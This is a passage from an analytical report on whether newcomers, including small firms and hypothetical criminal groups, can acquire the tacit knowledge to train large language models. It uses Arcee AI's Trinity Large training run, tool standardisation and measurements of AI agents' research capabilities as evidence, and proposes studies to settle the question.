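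One could test the effect of hiring by comparing new laboratories with similar clusters and counting the months each took, once its chips were running, to produce a model that matched a fixed standard. The comparison would need a dozen or more laboratories, some led by people with frontier experience and some by good engineers without it. Travel restrictions offer a second test. If Li is right about tacit knowledge, Chinese developers should keep up in methods that American companies publish and fall behind in those they keep secret.

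Espionage is the hardest to measure, because the thief and often the victim want to keep it secret. The most useful evidence would be a dated theft followed by a change in the thief's training code. If a company adopted a stolen method in March and others published it in November, the theft saved at most eight months. Court records might one day establish such dates, but probably long after the methods were obsolete.

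## Whether small organisations can learn to train large models

A state can afford several failed training runs while its engineers learn. A small organisation usually has money for only one serious attempt, so it has to rely on others for much of what it needs. Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, made one in 2025 and described it with unusual frankness. It had about 30 employees, according to VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking*. Until then it had mostly adapted other developers' models for business customers, using 64 chips. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch.

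### Arcee's first large model

Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023 after working on the commercial side of Hugging Face and at Roboflow, another software company. Arcee had $30 million in the bank when he decided that it would build its own models. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent 65% to 70% of its capital on the effort. Its 2025 models together cost about $20 million, including salaries, chips and data.

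The company worked up to Trinity Large in steps. It released a conventional model with 4.5 billion parameters in July 2025, then trained two small Trinity models of the same type as Trinity Large. All three Trinity models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many small networks (the experts) and use only a few of them for each token. The table draws on *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), on the Interconnects interview with three of the company's leaders, *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, and on The Decoder for the length of the last run. The final column applies the rule C ≈ 6ND, with N as the number of parameters active for each token.

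| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Chips | Main run | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion (1 billion) | 10 trillion | 512 | Just over 30 days | 6 × 10^22 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion (3 billion) | 10 trillion | 512 | About 45 days | 2 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 2,048 | 33 days | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Trinity Large took about seven times as many operations as Trinity Mini and two-thirds as many as South Korea's A.X K1.

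Arcee's team spent about two months choosing a design, largely by reading. Lucas Atkins, the chief technology officer, told Interconnects that the team looked for methods that another laboratory had used, that came from a reputable group, or that had convincing published trials. One of its riskier choices was Muon, a newer alternative to the AdamW optimizer. Moonshot AI had just trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, so Arcee knew it could work on a large model. Lambert, who conducted the interview, said the Allen Institute for AI would have wanted serious evidence of its own before choosing Muon. Arcee left out two other promising techniques because it was already trying so many new things.

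Newcomers can now calculate the spread of initial parameters for a model of any size, whereas Hugging Face had to guess it for Kimi K2. Sirovatka and colleagues give the rule 0.5/√d, where d is the model's width. It yields 0.006 for DeepSeek-V3, which is 7,168 wide, and 0.009 for Trinity Large, which is 3,072 wide.

Copying published methods also caused unexpected problems. Arcee took a pattern for splitting long numbers into groups of three digits from a published paper. In early runs, a single document with a very long string of digits could stall the software for minutes. The engineers replaced the pattern and published the fix.

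The worst trouble came at full size. During the first ten days, attempts at the main run started well, with graphs much like those of the smaller models, and then collapsed after about a trillion tokens. The fault involved the router, which in Trinity Large sends each token to four of the 256 experts in a layer. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little. DeepSeek's published remedy gives each expert a bias that makes the router more or less likely to choose it, and after each step changes every bias by the same amount γ:

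change in bias = γ × sign(n̄ − nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of tokens that expert i received and n̄ is the average. An expert that is slightly too popular therefore gets as large a correction as one that is badly overloaded, and the biases never settle. Arcee's engineers suspected that this overshooting was upsetting the run, so they made the correction shrink as the load evened out:

change in bias = λ × tanh(κ(n̄ − nᵢ)/n̄),

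with λ = 0.0005 and κ = 2. The function tanh roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. An expert with 1% too many tokens now gets a correction of about 0.00001, a fiftieth of the maximum. The engineers also smoothed the corrections over time. This was only one of the steps they took to stabilise the run, so its share of the credit is unclear, but Trinity Large then finished training without a loss spike.

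Arcee had practised on two smaller models, but the problem appeared only on the large one. Its engineers had not met it before, and fixed it partly by reasoning about a published formula. Good engineers can evidently replace some experience with analysis, but learning this way was expensive. Those ten days cost about $1 million to $2.5 million if all 2,048 chips were running and each cost between $2 and $5 an hour, a range assumed for illustration.

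Long documents were making some batches of text too uneven, so the team's engineers wrote a program that mixed documents more thoroughly. It cut their measure of unevenness by 46% in a small trial, and they took the risk of introducing it mid-run, for the last stage of training, instead of waiting for their next model. The measure then fell by a factor of about four, although the data changed at the same time and may explain part of the drop.

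New hardware caused further delays. Trinity Large was among the first large models trained on NVIDIA's B300 chips. The chips had recurring faults, and the data centre took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Early versions of PyTorch did not fully support the chips and later ones ran slowly, so the engineers had to search for a version that worked well. On average each chip did about 230 trillion useful operations a second, hardly more than Hugging Face got from older, slower chips. Atkins said the team knew it was not getting the most out of the B300s.

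The finished model was well behind the frontier. Arcee had aimed to match the base model of GLM-4.5, which Zhipu AI released in July 2025, so even if it fully succeeded, it would only match a model that was six months old. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models of 2025 were six to ten months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. Adding the two lags gives 12 to 16 months, though the second was measured only on cyber tasks. Arcee's reinforcement learning was also less developed than its main training. Atkins said that it needed much more work and that the next step was to go from about ten practice environments to a hundred.

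### Whether Arcee needed veterans

McQuade's earlier work was commercial, and Arcee says it had never trained anything remotely like Trinity Large. It therefore did not succeed by hiring a team that had already trained such models, as xAI largely did, but it had help from other specialists. Prime Intellect, which managed its clusters, employed seven of the technical report's 23 named authors, including the first two. DatologyAI, a data company, selected all the text for the main training and generated more than 8 trillion tokens for it. Arcee's engineers could learn from both companies while they worked, which is how people usually acquire tacit knowledge.

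Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day. Lambert thought this was a reasonable minimum for a serious effort, and added that a team without a data supplier could download the best open dataset and accept a slightly worse result. Hugging Face's estimate of two or three people covers only the main training of a model like Llama 3, while Arcee's 13 people also did the post-training and developed new methods.

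Practising on small models is much cheaper. Lambert recalled that a one-billion-parameter model in the Allen Institute's OLMo series took about eleven days to train on 128 chips. At $2 per chip-hour that is less than $70,000, which many small companies could afford. The institute gained experience partly by training models of this size and partly by adapting larger ones, as it did with Tülu 3. Hugging Face had also trained several models before SmolLM3. Neither organisation had to learn everything in one run, and Arcee's two smaller models also let it spread some of its learning over several runs.

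xAI reached the frontier in 28 months and Arcee reached a level perhaps a year behind it in six. xAI had both famous founders and a cluster of 100,000 chips, so the comparison cannot separate experience from computing power. It does suggest that a small company can do without frontier veterans if it accepts a lower target.

One success is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. A start-up whose model failed would have had few reasons to publish a technical report, and its investors might have preferred that it didn't. Arcee spent $20 million of its $30 million, so it could not have paid for the whole project again. Repeating only the main run, about 1.6 million chip-hours, would have cost $3 million to $8 million at the prices assumed above, so Arcee could perhaps have recovered from one failure late in training. It had also given up most of its customer work, because the same 13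 people would have had to do it.

McQuade said that almost all the leading venture capital firms had turned Arcee down, according to 凤凰网's *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from that August. In September 2026 Arcee raised money at a valuation of more than $1 billion, and a source told Fortune that the amount was at least $150 million. A firm that trains one good model can thus raise the money for the next, which makes legitimate small companies more dangerous competitors than one would expect from their first budgets.

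### What a criminal group would lack

Most of Arcee's advantages depended on being able to work openly. The table lists the main ones alongside what a criminal group might use instead.

| Advantage | What Arcee had | A criminal group's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Open hiring | Researchers who publish under their own names | A front company whose staff do not know its purpose |
| Supplier support | Prime Intellect's engineers and DatologyAI's data | Rented chips and public data |
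| Public feedback | Users who could test its smaller models first | Public forums and anonymous questions |
| Stable premises | One team that stayed together for six months | Remote work, or a country that tolerates the group |
| Freedom to fail | Ten bad days that cost only money | A large reserve of cash |

The strongest argument for these substitutes is that training a language model is legal and ordinary. A gang could train one openly and hide only its purpose, whereas a cult growing anthrax has to hide the work itself. A front company could advertise for engineers, rent a cluster and publish a harmless version of its model, and to its suppliers it would look much like Arcee or any other start-up. The richest criminal groups could afford this, since some could pay $20 million from the proceeds of a single crime.

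The evidence that money can buy hidden expertise comes mainly from states. According to Dennis, Iran appears to have brought in Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, to teach its engineers about the electronics for fast detonators. This suggests that a single recruit can supply a well-defined skill. Libya tried to buy far more. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan apparently promised it a complete system for making nuclear weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Libya would have depended on Khan for every skill, and he could have sold it faulty equipment without its noticing.

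If a gang hired one training engineer, nobody else in the group could tell whether a failed run was due to bad luck, incompetence or fraud. A front company with a dozen honest engineers would avoid this problem, but more people could become suspicious or talk. Aum Shinrikyo had money and committed staff but still lost know-how when it moved its biological work.

No criminal group is known to have trained a large model, but this may reflect a lack of motive more than a lack of ability. Trinity Large is free to download, and criminals already use finished models. A group would spend $20 million on its own model only if it needed something that no available model could do, and its first attempt would probably be weaker than the models it could already get. The organisational obstacles are real, but it is currently impossible to tell how large they are because hardly any criminals have a reason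 to try training a model.

### How skill moves into tools

These obstacles matter less if the work needs fewer skilled people. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers standardised the skill and built it into a machine, so laboratory staff now need to learn only how to operate it. Particle accelerators changed in the same way, and factories can now buy one more advanced than Lawrence's cyclotron for work such as making computer chips.

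Tools replace skill in stages. Somebody first discovers which conditions matter, then writes them down, and finally builds a device or program that controls them automatically. Its users no longer need the original skill, only a lesser one. In model training, the last stage is inexpensive because a program can be copied at almost no cost. Any team that uses Arcee's routing formula avoids the problem it was designed to fix, even if the team doesn't understand why the old formula overshot.

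Arcee built its training software on public code. It started from TorchTitan, a public framework for training large models, took its version of the Muon optimiser from a public collection of code, and used other free programs to save memory. It still had to change TorchTitan heavily, because its model's design and its chips were new. Training differs from PCR, where a machine runs the same reaction every day, because a developer that wants a better model keeps changing the process. Tools therefore reduce the skill needed to repeat last year's work much faster than the skill needed to train a better model.

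Tools also help hobbyists become skilled. Dennis notes that almost every technically minded man in America between the wars had built or modified a radio, and that young physicists brought those skills to the bomb project. Muon similarly became popular among enthusiasts who compete to train a small language model fastest. These competitions are public, so a small company can recruit entrants and anyone can read the winning code.

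### What AI agents can supply

An AI agent can do more than a fixed tool because it can read an error message, change the code and try again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

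If the trend continued, a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would come within reach after

3.6 × log₂(167/27) ≈ 9.5 months.

A team could give small trials to an agent that fails half the time, since a failure wastes little and the agent can start again, but it could not trust that agent with a costly training run.

The closest test to actual training work is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts a model. METR randomly gave each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and because everybody had an AI system, it does not show what people could do without one. But the task is a real part of training work,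 and a faster script also uses less chip time, which matters greatly to a group with few chips.

Agents are weaker where nobody can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the new AI ability tests designed by models to be useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training a large model involves some work that can be checked quickly and some that can't. When an engineer fixes the bug that gave every chip the same random seed, the loss improves, which confirms the diagnosis. But nobody can check a prediction that a small trial's result will hold at a hundred times the scale until somebody has paid for the large run.

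An agent also cannot make the large run cheaper. Arcee's router failed after about a trillion tokens, which took about two days at the run's average speed. Testing each proposed repair at full scale would therefore have used about 95,000 chip-hours and cost $190,000 to $480,000 at the assumed prices. An agent could suggest fifty repairs in an hour, but the team could afford to test only a few of them at full scale. Beginners lack the skill to choose those few, and METR's tests suggest that models have not yet mastered it.

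The leading companies still supervise their agents closely. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure does not show how expert that human had to be. Some contributions may have been a single sentence of instruction, which a beginner could give, and a rich company has good reasons to supervise more than it must. Still, a team with no experienced member would lack a check that a leading laboratory uses for most of its code changes.

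*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) is weak evidence about whether AI can help novices train models, although some people cite biology as a reason to expect little from AI help. It reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, where help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. In a laboratory, the novice must do the physical work, and the model has only the information that the novice notices and describes. An agent working on a cluster can read every log, edit the code itself and repeat an experiment exactly. The models in the trial were also more than a year older than the ones a team would use now, and a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit.

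### Why the leaders gain from the same agents

Leading firms and states can use all these tools too, and they have more chips to run them on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study which found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. METR warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations. Even the low end of the range would mean that a leading company gets a large benefit from its own agents.

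When everyone's progress speeds up equally, a small company can seem to be catching up with the leader even though the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose the company is D points behind on some index of ability and both improve by r points a year. The company is D/r years behind, and it will reach a fixed level G points above its present one in G/r years. If agents double r for both, it reaches that level in half the time and is half as many years behind, but it is still D points behind. The faster progress therefore helps a group that wants only a certain ability, such as finding software flaws, but not a rival that wants to match the leader.

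The leaders may gain more than the followers, in which case D would grow. Anthropic can use Mythos, its strongest model, in its own research, but most small companies can't get access to it. A criminal group might have to rely on open-weight agents, which are about half a year behind in ability, because the provider of a closed model could notice the project and close the group's account. An honest company doesn't have that problem and can rent the best public agents by the hour.

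### Observations that would settle the question

METR's design could test whether agents replace experience. Researchers would recruit small teams of good programmers who had never trained a large model, give each team 64 chips, and randomly assign it a current agent, a mid-2025 model or no AI help. They would plant known faults in the training code, such as the shared random seed, and count the chip-hours each team wasted before finding them. Experienced engineers would do the same task. If the beginners with current agents wasted about as few chip-hours as the experienced engineers, agents would already supply most of the skill needed at that scale.

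Faults that appear late in a run would need a different test. The K2 team has released checkpoints and logs of its loss spikes, so a new team could start shortly before a known failure and try to get past it. This would take a small fraction of the compute needed for a full run. Some spikes might not recur on different chips, so the organisers would first have to confirm that the chosen failure did.

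A count of failed attempts would show how typical Arcee is. Companies that rent out clusters know which customers booked more than a thousand chips for a month. They could report anonymously how many of those customers finished a model and how many had an experienced person in charge. Know-how would be a minor obstacle for honest small firms if most beginners finished, but Arcee would look lucky if only one in ten did.

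The clearest sign that a criminal group had learned to train large models would be a model on a seized server that was not derived from any published one. Investigators could check this by comparing its parameters with those of known models, since an adapted copy usually stays close to its original. One such model would prove that at least one group had overcome the barrier. If criminals started renting large clusters through front companies and still released no models of their own, that would be much better evidence of a barrier than the current absence of such models.
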